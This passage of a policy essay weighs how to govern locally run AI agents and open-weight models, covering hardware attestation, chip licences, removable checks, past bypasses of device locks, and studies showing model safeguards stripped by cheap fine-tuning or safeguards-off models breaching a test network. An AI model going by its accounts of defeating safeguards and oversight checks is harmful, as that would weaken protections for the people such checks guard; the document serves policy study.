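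Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had just begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had accepted. According to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

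Some of Amazon's reasons concern safety. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, although Meta says Muse can't see passwords. In a statement about Comet, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with restaurants. But Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and it has been testing a feature that lets its own customers buy from other companies' websites. A shop that decides which agents may use its site will consider its own sales, so there is already a real risk that only approved agents will remain usable.

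If an agent ran entirely on its owner's machine, Amazon would have no company to sue, as it did Perplexity, or to ask, as it could Meta. By the court's reasoning, the owner is the one visiting the store, and Amazon could close her account for breaking its terms. It would first have to detect the agent, perhaps from its speed or click pattern, but an owner with the source code can change both.

### Weights copy freely, chips do not

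A model's parameters, or weights, can spread around the world in a day, but a chip is a physical object that few companies know how to make. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) concludes that governments should leave open-weight models available and build the controls into hardware.

Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics chips that AI needs, so downloadable models are one of the few ways for many poorer countries to build their own AI systems. Gomes expects that restricting these models without offering an alternative would push people towards informal channels and foreign providers that nobody can audit. Restrictions would also leave models' safeguards easy to remove. Researchers have stripped a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. They did this to an open model and also to a closed one, through a service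 that lets customers adjust it.

Gomes is right that download limits miss a lot, but some of the same evidence counts against controlling hardware. To show that people evade restrictions, Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's data-centre chips. So physical goods get past controls too, although more slowly than files. And if removing safeguards takes so little computing, a limit on computing won't prevent it. Gomes makes this criticism of the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Yet the paper proposes caps on computing as part of the answer.

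### Attestation and offline licences

Hardware control relies on a few mechanisms, including attestation, a cryptographic proof from a device about what software it is running. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip, and when the device starts, the chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. To check the device, someone sends it a random number. The chip signs the number together with the fingerprints, and the checker verifies the signature against the manufacturer's records. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer.

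An offline licence limits how much a chip can do. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) describe it as a signed authorisation with a budget and an expiry date, which the chip checks without contacting anyone. When the budget or the time runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains a new licence. This requires a counter the owner can't reset and a clock she can't turn back.

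Two further ideas build on these. Workload attestation would show which model a chip ran and how much computing it used. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would add a programmable layer to AI chips that could enforce rules such as a hard cap on capability.

| Mechanism | Data-centre chips | Home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of basic software | On sale, for example in Nvidia's H100 | In phones and in the security chip of Windows 11 PCs |
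| Workload attestation | Research and prototypes | Nothing on sale |
| Offline licence for AI computing | Research and prototypes | Nothing on sale |
| FlexHEG | Research and prototypes | Nothing on sale |

Many banking apps already use home attestation to avoid running on modified phones, which makes the confirmation step in the invoice payment more trustworthy. But this attestation covers only the phone's system and the bank's app, not the agent on the owner's computer or the model on her graphics card.

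The other proposals suit data centres better, because a few thousand large customers buy most of the chips and use them for work that governments might want to count. Gaming cards go to millions of people, who mostly use them for games. Even if every new card came with a licence check next year, the cards people already own would still run today's models. Gomes lists such legacy hardware among the unsolved problems. Earlier locks on consumer devices don't have an encouraging record either.

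A cap on total computing would also be a very poor way to detect misuse at home. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations to produce each token, or fragment of text, because it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. If a fake invoice and its cover email take 1,000 tokens, five hundred such pairs take about 2.7 × 10^16 operations. The AI Act's threshold is roughly 370 million times higher. At 50 tokens a second, a gaming card would finish the job in just under three hours, and a cap low enough to prevent this would stop people from playing video games first.

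In a design by Chandra and colleagues, the people affected by an agent would vote with a special currency on whether its chips get another licence. Chandra and colleagues accept a related limit, restricting the design to agents whose impact grows with the computing they use and excluding catastrophic or irreversible harm.

### Harms that need no outside service

Some harms never involve a bank or a shop. Once someone has an image model, they can make sexual images of a neighbour on their own computer without an account anywhere. An agent identifier doesn't help because no outside service is there to check it, and cloud companies can't intervene because the work doesn't run on their machines. A computing cap wouldn't prevent it either, since a gaming card can produce such an image in seconds.

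The only hardware check that could plausibly prevent this is one that refuses to run unapproved models. A list of forbidden models wouldn't be enough, because altered copies wouldn't match it. The card would also need to distinguish a model from a game or a video editor, and it would stop students, researchers and hobbyists from running anything they had trained themselves. Services can act only if she shares the pictures. A website can then remove them and identify the account that posted them, but other people may already have copies.

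Planning an attack offline is equally invisible at first, but most attacks require something from outside. A hacker has to connect to the victim's computers, where the victim's defences can respond. Someone who wants to make a poison or a pathogen has to obtain materials, and a supplier can ask who the buyer is and what the materials are for, whether or not an AI model drew up the list. An attacker who needs only a kitchen knife and a timetable would not have to go through such a supplier.

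## The case for leaving control with the owner

A graphics card that ran only approved models would stop some people from making abusive images, but it would also restrict what every other owner could run. Many people in open-source software don't think the benefit justifies the restriction. They think a personal computer should do what its owner tells it, and that anyone who wants to prevent harm should pursue the people who cause it or protect the people and systems they target.

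This idea is much older than AI agents. The free-software movement, which Richard Stallman started in the 1980s, holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose. OpenClaw's maintainers make a similar assumption when they aim to protect the owner without restricting her choices.

### What owners gain

Confidentiality is the most practical benefit. In *Local AI Governance*, Sokhansanj (2025), an engineer and lawyer, points out that a hosted provider may log what lawyers type about their clients. The log could leak, and the client might lose legal privilege, which normally keeps such conversations out of court. Hospitals have similar worries, and researchers have used local models to anonymise radiology reports. Krejsa and von Davier recommend incentives for locally run AI in *Agents of Change*, a policy brief from Carnegie Mellon University. They argue that local AI lets organisations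 use capable models while sending sensitive data out less often.

Local models also keep working when a provider changes its prices or terms, and nobody can withdraw a model that is already on the owner's disk. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both for every customer. A firm that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop work.

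Sokhansanj's third concern is political speech. Hosted providers can log every prompt, and their models often refuse legitimate requests related to teaching and political organising. An activist with a local model can draft campaign material without a company or a government reading it, but the model may still refuse. In Sokhansanj's laptop tests, Google's Gemma 3 declined to promote revolution against any government, including China's. An uncensored version of Qwen3 answered similar prompts with instructions for attacks on buildings and mass killings.

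Confidentiality is a reason to allow local models but not to leave them unchecked, because a filter on the lawyer's own machine that reported nothing to anyone would leave her clients' secrets safe. The activist has a stronger case against any filter she can't remove, because it could block her leaflet even if it reported nothing.

### Who runs local models

There seems to be no good public survey of who runs models at home or why. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. That shows strong demand, but a download count doesn't show how many people used a model or what they wanted it for.

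Evidence of harm is just as limited. Sokhansanj cites a Russian-backed propaganda outlet that published 2.4 times as many articles a day after adopting GPT-3, and state-supported hackers who used GPT-4, according to Microsoft and OpenAI. Both cases involved hosted models. OpenAI could watch those hackers because it ran the model, but nobody can notice the same activity on a home computer. The shortage of documented local cases is therefore weak evidence of how much misuse there is.

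Laboratory evidence shows that local models could write election disinformation. In one experiment that Sokhansanj describes, small models that are now long out of date wrote it, and more than half the time people couldn't tell it from human writing.

### Responsibility at each point of control

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert (2026) argues that whoever controls a decision should answer for it. Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and says he favours open-weight models. He would make model developers responsible for testing and release, distributors for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse.

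If the invoice agent pays a supplier twice, then under his principle whoever let it pay without approval is responsible. That is the harness's developers if they made this the default, or the owner if she changed the setting. If the owner uses it to send five hundred fake invoices, she is responsible, just as someone running a fraudulent website built with Drupal is responsible for that site.

Buytaert once wanted an equivalent of the American drug regulator for software, but now prefers the way governments regulate driving. Carmakers certify their vehicles, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The bar comparison fits an uploader who advertises a model for hacking much better than it fits a model hub, because a bartender can see the customer, while Hugging Face usually knows very little about who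 downloads a model.

The principle also leaves open how responsible a developer is for misuse it could foresee. Anyone who releases an open-weight model today knows that somebody will probably remove its safeguards, but cannot control what people do with it after release.

### Protection the owner can switch off

Sokhansanj supports safeguards as long as the owner controls them. He proposes "ethical runtime environments", optional layers of software around a local model in which the owner sets the limits. A therapist could block output that might harm vulnerable patients, and parents could set boundaries for their children. The software would also check that nobody had tampered with the model. If the model crossed a limit, the software would shut it down unless the owner expressly allowed it to continue.

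Newer tools already do parts of this. ActPlane, for example, enforces the owner's rules from inside the operating system. The last step of Sokhansanj's design is a permission prompt, and it has the same weakness as any other.

What matters to supporters of owner control is whether she can refuse a check on her own machine. They can accept conditions that a bank sets for its own systems, because the bank controls those. Applied to the enforcement points, the view comes out roughly like this:

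| Enforcement point | What supporters can accept | What they would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Prompts and reviewers she can switch off | A reviewer she can't remove |
| Operating system | Containers whose limits she sets | Limits that only the system's maker can change |
| Registry or model hub | Scans and warnings | A device that installs only approved add-ons or models |
| App store | Review of the apps in the store | A ban on apps from anywhere else |
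| Outside services | A bank's conditions for making payments | A general power to inspect her computer |
| Chips | Attestation she chooses to use | A licence she needs before running a model |

This covers most of what works against agent errors and outside attacks. The real disagreement is about owner misuse.

Sokhansanj proposes two ways to address misuse without interfering with anyone's computer. One is shared oversight of open-source projects. Public repositories show a project's code, documentation and often its training data, so volunteers could flag dangerous projects early and certify responsible ones. 10a Labs' search of GitHub for applications built on uncensored models suggests this is feasible. But such oversight covers only what people publish, and an anonymous developer has little reputation to lose.

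Sokhansanj's other proposal is a liability safe harbour, a law that would protect developers and users from liability for harm they couldn't reasonably have foreseen, provided they had taken specified precautions. A developer might have to test the model for misuse and document its abilities, while a user would have to follow the model's safety guidelines. He fears that people will hide their work without such protection. Ohio has a similar law for data breaches, though critics say safe harbour laws mostly give powerful companies immunity. A California bill introduced in 2025 was narrower than his proposal, covering only model developers who accepted outside oversight.

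A safe harbour would give careful owners a reason to keep their safeguards on, but it wouldn't influence a fraudster, who intends the harm. It could also leave a victim with nobody to sue if the law protects the developer and the user is anonymous.

### Protecting the targets instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore look for defences that don't depend on making every model safe or keeping models from people who would misuse them. They want resilience, the ability of people and institutions to withstand misuse and recover from it, to become central, and they call it the most neglected defence today. They still favour a broad mix of defences.

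The fake invoices show the appeal of leaving control with the owner. If the five hundred firms match every invoice to an order before paying, the fraud fails whether a person, a hosted model or an uncensored one wrote the fakes, and nobody has to know what is running on the sender's computer.

The best evidence comes from computer security. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent software built for authorised security testing, with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's conclusion that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by good security practice.

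This supports resilience because the defences already exist, and they work against attackers who use resold access or live abroad, whom a check on British home computers would never reach. But the NCSC can judge only the attacks that somebody noticed, and it warns that later tools may be stealthier than the current ones, which it describes as noisy and easy to detect. Its finding is also about what organisations could prevent if they followed good practice, and many don't.

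A test published a week later makes the finding look less comforting. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, designed with the NCSC to follow many good security practices and with no way in deliberately left open. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke through in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven of its completed attempts, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

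Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than the institute had intended. A real company that monitors its systems might well stop such an attack. But the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability during 2027, though the first of them will probably be too big to run on a home computer.

### When defenders are slow

The NCSC now wants organisations to patch systems connected to the internet within hours. Many take weeks, and some old systems can't be secured at all. The workload is also growing. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

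Defenders can't simply hand the work to AI either. Martin (2026) summarises the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender's agent works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, and it often gets no clear sign of whether it has succeeded. A person therefore has to approve each step, and Chismon says autonomous defence isn't ready to be relied on.

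Supporters of resilience can answer that organisations have to patch faster anyway, because hostile states and criminals will get capable models whatever happens to home computers. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to assume attackers will get in, and prepare to detect them and recover. This is sensible, since backups and isolation help even when a patch comes too late. But a small firm with no security staff can't patch within hours by itself. It needs software that updates automatically and suppliers who take on the work, so resilience also depends on companies the firm doesn't control.

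### People who can't protect themselves

If a neighbour makes a fake nude image from a woman's holiday photo, she can't protect herself by patching software. Keeping every picture of herself off the internet would be difficult and wouldn't stop a neighbour with a camera. Sokhansanj cites research in which contributors to an open-source deepfake project said that openness would limit the harm, partly because people would learn that such fakes exist. That awareness helps against deception, but an image can humiliate someone even when everybody knows it is fake.

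Supporters of owner control would punish whoever makes a harmful image and have websites remove it. Sokhansanj adds that authorities would have to monitor personal computers to find out what people generate at home, which he considers impractical and a violation of individual rights. This is a strong argument against monitoring, but under owner control victims get help only after the harm, and only if they find out who did it.

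Resilience is weakest here. Filters on hosted image tools and takedowns at model hubs would help her more, and neither requires access to anyone's computer.

### Harm too large to absorb

Suppose ten million people run capable agents at home and one in a million of them, or ten people, wants to kill as many strangers as possible. A country can cope with ten more fraudsters, but might not cope with ten people whose models make a deadly pathogen much easier to produce. Resilience can limit the damage, but no society should plan to suffer one such attack and learn from it.

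Buytaert accepts an exception: a government could block a model's release if it had clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, though he thinks one eventually will.

CFG takes a middle position. The better developers can demonstrate that a model is safe, the more openly they may release it. Public bodies such as AI safety institutes would define the risk thresholds and the tests. CFG stresses that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and it also wants investment in resilience. By Buytaert's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly considers open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but thinks sufficiently capable models,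 open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it could benefit from rules that delay open competitors.

Buytaert and CFG disagree mainly about the burden of proof. He wants a government to show that a release is dangerous, while CFG wants the developer to show that it is safe. Buytaert's rule seems better for fraud and ordinary hacking, because societies can observe the harm and respond. CFG's is more convincing for weapons that could kill thousands, since the clear evidence Buytaert asks for might arrive only after the weights are public.

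But his second condition is a serious problem for CFG's proposal. CFG itself notes that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek openly released a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, but the example shows how little one developer's caution achieves if another publishes a similar model. Graded release would need common thresholds in at least the United States and China, and it wouldn't affect models people have already downloaded.

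## Whether a check can survive an owner who wants it removed

The models people have already downloaded are on home computers whose owners can alter almost anything on them. Many engineers conclude that no check on such a machine can constrain its owner. Others reply that very few owners try to remove a check.

### The argument from control

The first view rests on three premises:

1. The owner administers the machine, so she can replace any program on it and change any policy in its operating system.
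2. She can alter the harness and the model, or get other copies of them.
3. What she wants to do doesn't depend on anyone who can tell whether the check is still there.

If all three are true, a check lasts only as long as the owner wants it. She can turn off the approval prompts, install a harness that ignores containment, or replace the operating system. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion about models. A user can trivially disable a filter that sits outside the model, and with enough further training she can undo any safeguard inside it. According to the paper, developers can at most hope to make harmful changes "sufficiently onerous".

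But the owner often doesn't fully control the machine or the model. The owner of an iPhone doesn't fully administer it, because its hardware enforces Apple's decisions about which apps may run, as CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, points out. On a managed work computer, the employer is the administrator. If the model runs on a company's servers, the owner can't alter it or the filters around it, though she can switch to another provider.

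The third premise fails whenever she needs a service that checks her device. Many video games do this with a security chip in the player's computer. She can still modify the computer, but then she may not be able to play.

According to an earlier CNAS report (2024), locks of this kind are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Owners always have that access but rarely have the resources for such an attack.

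For a fully local agent on a home PC, the first two premises hold. The third depends on the task, since sending money requires a bank but the agent can make a fake nude image of a neighbour without any outside party.

### The argument from friction

People who defend removable checks mostly accept that owners could remove them, but expect that many won't because they lack the skill, time or resolve. Someone who thinks of making a fake image on an impulse may give up when the first program refuses.

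A check that an owner can remove helps only if some of the people who would do harm won't make the effort to remove it and can't easily find an equally good tool without it. The harm must also be one where stopping only some people is worthwhile. Halving the number of fake nude images would spare many victims, but stopping half of the people who want to release a pathogen would still leave a catastrophe possible.

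The main weakness of such a check is that one person can work out how to remove it for everyone. Suppose finding a method takes an expert 40 hours, and 10,000 people want the check gone. Very few would remove it if each had to repeat that work, but if the expert publishes a program that does it in five minutes, the difficulty of finding a method no longer stops the others. Ready-made uncensored models already work like this, since the person who downloads one doesn't need to know how to make it.

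So the strength of a check against ordinary owners depends on the effort, risk and loss that removal involves for the last user, not the first. Packaging the removal method doesn't always eliminate these. The manufacturer may fix the flaw, the package may itself be malware, or the owner may lose something she values each day the lock is off. All three have happened with locks on consumer devices.

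### NVIDIA's limit on mining

In early 2021 graphics cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that its new RTX 3060 would mine at half speed and that it would sell separate cards to professional miners. NVIDIA estimated that miners had bought between $100 million and $300 million of its cards in a quarter, but said it couldn't accurately track what people did with them (CoinDesk, *Nvidia Estimates Ethereum Miners Contributed 2%-6% of Q4 Revenue*).

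NVIDIA itself caused the limit's first failure, less than three weeks after the card went on sale. Knight reported in *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter* that a test version of the company's driver switched the limit off. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but other sites had already copied it, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

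That May, NVIDIA extended the limit to three more models. Its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* specified that the limit applied only to newly made cards, so cards people already owned kept their full speed.

Developers of mining software then gradually weakened the limit. One program got the restricted cards to about 70% of full speed. After roughly a year, the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on at least the RTX 3080 Ti, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* describes. Results on other cards were mixed, and some supposed unlocking tools were malware.

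Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022. The next month NVIDIA dropped the limit without mentioning it in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). By then some miners were calling it "pointless" (PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

There seem to be no figures on how many miners used the bypasses. Most who could use them probably did, because a faster card earned more money and ordinary mining software included them. Still, the limit slowed many miners' cards somewhat for about a year, which is a larger effect than one would expect from the control argument.

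A lock on home AI models, such as the proposed chip licences, would be harder to make work than a limit on Ethereum mining, because mining is one repetitive calculation that a driver can detect.

### Phones and consoles

Phone makers withhold administrator rights from owners. Getting those rights is called rooting on Android and jailbreaking on an iPhone. Hobbyists first jailbroke the iPhone within weeks of its launch in 2007, and for years they gave away tools that required little skill. Some Android makers let owners unlock their phones officially.

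Even so, few people rooted or jailbroke their phones. *Data Security on Mobile Devices* (2021) cites Google data showing that 5.6% of active Android devices were rooted in 2017, a figure that includes phones rooted by malware without the owner's consent. *Rooted Androids, Jailbroken iPhones Found in Enterprises* (Kawamoto, 2017) reported much lower rates from the security company Lookout, at 5 in 1,000 Android devices in businesses and 1 in 1,000 iPhones. Zimperium (2025), another security company, found that 1 in 400 of its customers' Android devices was rooted and 1 in 2,500 of their iPhones was jailbroken.

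The two companies' figures are probably too low for phone owners in general, since people have good reason not to tamper with a phone they use for work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rooted Devices 250 Times More Vulnerable to Compromise* attributes the decline both to tighter security and to manufacturers adding the customisation that people used to root their phones for, so a maker can also make a lock last longer by giving people less reason to break it.

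These are some of the best numbers in favour of friction, but they are weak evidence about owner misuse, because most people who left the lock alone had no use for what was behind it. A removal rate of 1 in 400 is 25 in every 10,000 owners. If one owner in 10,000 wants to commit fraud and has to remove the lock to do it, that person could easily be among the 25. The removal rate among people with a motive would be more useful, but nobody seems to have measured it.

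Games consoles have a larger group of owners with a motive to remove the check, because an unlocked console can run copied games. The protections on Sony's PlayStation 3 lasted nearly four years after its launch in November 2006, until sellers began offering a small plug-in device that let any buyer unlock the console. Those on Nintendo's Switch lasted just over a year, until researchers published a flaw in its main chip in April 2018. Nintendo could correct the flaw in new consoles but not in the millions it had already sold.

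Both companies banned altered consoles from their online services, so owners who wanted to play online had a reason to keep the lock. There is no reliable public count of how many owners removed it anyway.

### Attestation on Android

Google instead lets an owner root her phone but uses attestation to tell apps that she has. An app requests a signed verdict about the phone and passes it to its developer's server, which decides whether to provide the service.

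MacDonald (2026) recounts how Google replaced its first system, SafetyNet, with Play Integrity, introduced in February 2022. SafetyNet stopped working entirely in January 2025. Some developers had mistakenly checked the verdict on the phone instead of on their own server, which let owners bypass the check. Hobbyists also released packages that defeated the older, software-based tests, and Google responded by relying more on proofs from the phone's security hardware.

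The current system has verdicts of different strictness. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* explains that a rooted phone can still qualify for the basic verdict. A much stricter verdict requires, among other things, security updates from the past year. An honest owner's phone therefore also fails if the manufacturer has issued no updates in that time.

The protection this gives depends on the app. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) examined 6,281 Android apps that use Play Integrity. In most cases, the Play Integrity request came from third-party code bundled with the app, not from the app's own developers. Many government apps still referred to SafetyNet. But most apps that used Play Integrity combined it with other defences, as Google recommends.

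Attestation is probably harder to defeat with a ready-made tool than the other locks are. A free tool can root a phone in minutes, but it can't make a bank accept the phone unless it also defeats the attestation, and Google can change that test from its own servers. An owner who removes the lock therefore loses access to services that require attestation. Attestation only works for activities that need a service, so it can't affect the images or text a model generates offline.

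### Ratings for permissions, sandboxes and off-switches

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI systems while people are using them: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. The ratings range from "currently deployable" to "speculative" and are based mainly on published research and documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. A second person re-rated seven of the 20 and gave five of them the same rating.

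Ansari rated 15 of the 20 measures as currently deployable, including action permissions, sandboxing and off-switches (a provider's power to slow, suspend or withdraw a service). The rating means only that a major provider already uses the underlying technology, so Ansari separately judged how well each measure would resist people working against it. Those people could be the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, or a fine-tuner who trains it further to change its behaviour. Each role has three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state.

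| Adversary | Capability | Action permissions | Sandboxing | Off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Low | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Deployer | Medium | Inadequate | Partial | Partial |
| Deployer | High | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |
| User | Low | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| User | Medium | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| User | High | Partial | Partial | Partial |
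| Fine-tuner | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | Medium | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Fine-tuner | High | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate |

Ansari considers the three measures not applicable to the developer, who does their work before anyone uses the model.

Ansari deliberately made the fine-tuner scores harsh by giving no credit for controls that survive retraining. Retraining can remove a model's own tendency to respect a limit, but not a sandbox or an account ban that a provider operates separately. The ratings are also one researcher's judgment, based on documents rather than the results of attacks.

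Ansari rated commercial providers and treated local use as a gap in coverage, so the table doesn't directly apply to home computers. The owner of a fully local agent is its deployer, user and fine-tuner at once, and she also runs the controls outside the model that might survive retraining. The check is therefore more vulnerable on her machine than any single row of the table suggests.

An owner's capability level also rises when experts share their work. An owner with no technical skill counts as a low-capability fine-tuner until she downloads a model that a much more capable fine-tuner has altered.

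For models running offline, Ansari falls back on controls in the hardware. A companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), discusses adapting the counters that Nvidia's data-centre chips already use to track their work. But *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) points out that whoever administers the computer can reset, forge or suppress those counters, so the first premise of the control argument applies to them too.

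### Safeguards inside the weights

If an owner can remove everything around the model, the remaining option is to change the model itself before release. Most developers train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or try to make it forget dangerous knowledge. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences of this type largely failed.

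Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, while earlier safeguards usually gave way within a few hundred steps.

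That is a large relative improvement, but it adds little to the cost in dollars. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that undoing the same safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had a suitable collection of text. Some people who might want to do it would also lack the expertise.

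Their own experiments used models that predict the properties of proteins. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, and then measured the cost of restoring the lost ability. The cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model they tested, which had 3 billion parameters.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter the training data and, as the model trains on what remains, regularly adjust it to become worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with one trained on the unfiltered data. At about a billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed around 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while one with the extra step needed 2.1 million.

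The advantage grew from 3 times in their smallest model to 20 times in the largest, so it may be even greater in models people would use. Twenty novels is still very little text, though. The figure isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the teams used different tests of recovery. The extra step also did some damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

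Filtering is also imprecise. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a filter that caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of what it removed was not target material. The paper proposes confining dangerous knowledge to particular parameters during training and deleting those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that a developer could then keep a complete version for trusted users.

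A more basic problem is that filtering protects less in an agent than in a chatbot without tools. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool, and an agent reads files and web pages all day. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Filtering out the knowledge needed to write a fake invoice, for example, would also remove the model's ability to write a real one.

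All of these results measure how hard it is for an expert to restore a model. Once someone uploads a restored model, others only need to download it. Durable safeguards therefore help most when the missing material is hard to find and model hubs also act against restored copies.

### Evidence that would settle it

Both sides are guessing about how ordinary owners behave. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off, so people readily use a switch the product offers. We can't tell from this figure how many would still turn the prompts off if they had to replace the harness to do it, or whether those who turned them off meant any harm.

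A harness maker could measure how often owners remove a check by randomly assigning willing users to versions in which the same check takes more or less effort to remove. After a few months, the maker could compare the removal rates and ask those who had removed the check why they did. The results would describe ordinary owners but miss most fraudsters, who are unlikely to volunteer.

The other useful evidence would come from measuring misuse before and after a distributor acts. When a hub removes a family of models, researchers could track downloads of the surviving copies. They could also count reports to victims' helplines, banks or the police, and compare them with reports of a similar harm that the removal couldn't have affected. If the control argument is right, misuse should fall and then rise again as copies spread. If friction matters, misuse should stay lower even though a determined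 person can find a copy.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, even for Civitai's ban. It would be difficult partly because, as Casper and colleagues stress, it is hard to track how people use open-weight models. Researchers would have to rely on harms that victims notice and report. That could work for fake images and invoice fraud, but attacks with pathogens are too rare for a before-and-after comparison.

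## What each check must see, and what that costs in privacy

Counting reports from victims doesn't reduce the privacy of people who run local models. Most other ways of finding misuse require someone to look at what agents do, and an agent's work reveals a lot about its owner. The invoice agent reads bank statements, letters from suppliers and probably a lot of private email. Chan and colleagues point out that if agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents is close to information about their users.

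The checks differ a lot in how much they need to read and who receives it.

| Check | What it reads | Who receives it | How long they keep it | Can the owner refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment on her own machine | File paths and network addresses | Nobody | Only if she keeps a log | Yes |
| Claude Code's auto mode | Her messages, the agent's commands, and the files and pages it opens | Anthropic | 30 days, or up to five years if she allows training (2025 consumer terms) | Yes, by switching mode |
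| Microsoft's agent discovery | Which agents run, their tools and what they access | Her employer, through Microsoft's services | Depends on the employer's settings | No, on a managed work computer |
| Skill scanning | The publisher's upload | The registry and its scanners | Indefinitely, since the upload is public | It doesn't read her data |
| Model hub account | Which gated models she requests | The hub and the uploader | The uploader can keep it indefinitely | Yes, if she finds an ungated copy |
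| App store | Which apps she installs | Apple or Google | At least as long as she has the account | Rarely on an iPhone |
| Agent identifier | Potentially the agent's owner, tools and goals | The service she uses | Up to the service; banks often keep records for five years or more | Yes, but she may lose the service |

Auto mode looks like the most intrusive of these checks. Its classifier began to catch more of Apollo's attacks mainly because Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

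An owner who uses a remote model gains little privacy by refusing the classifier, because Anthropic must still receive her messages and files for its model to do the work. If the agent is fully local, though, sending each command to a hosted reviewer would give up much of the confidentiality that a lawyer or a hospital gets from a local model.

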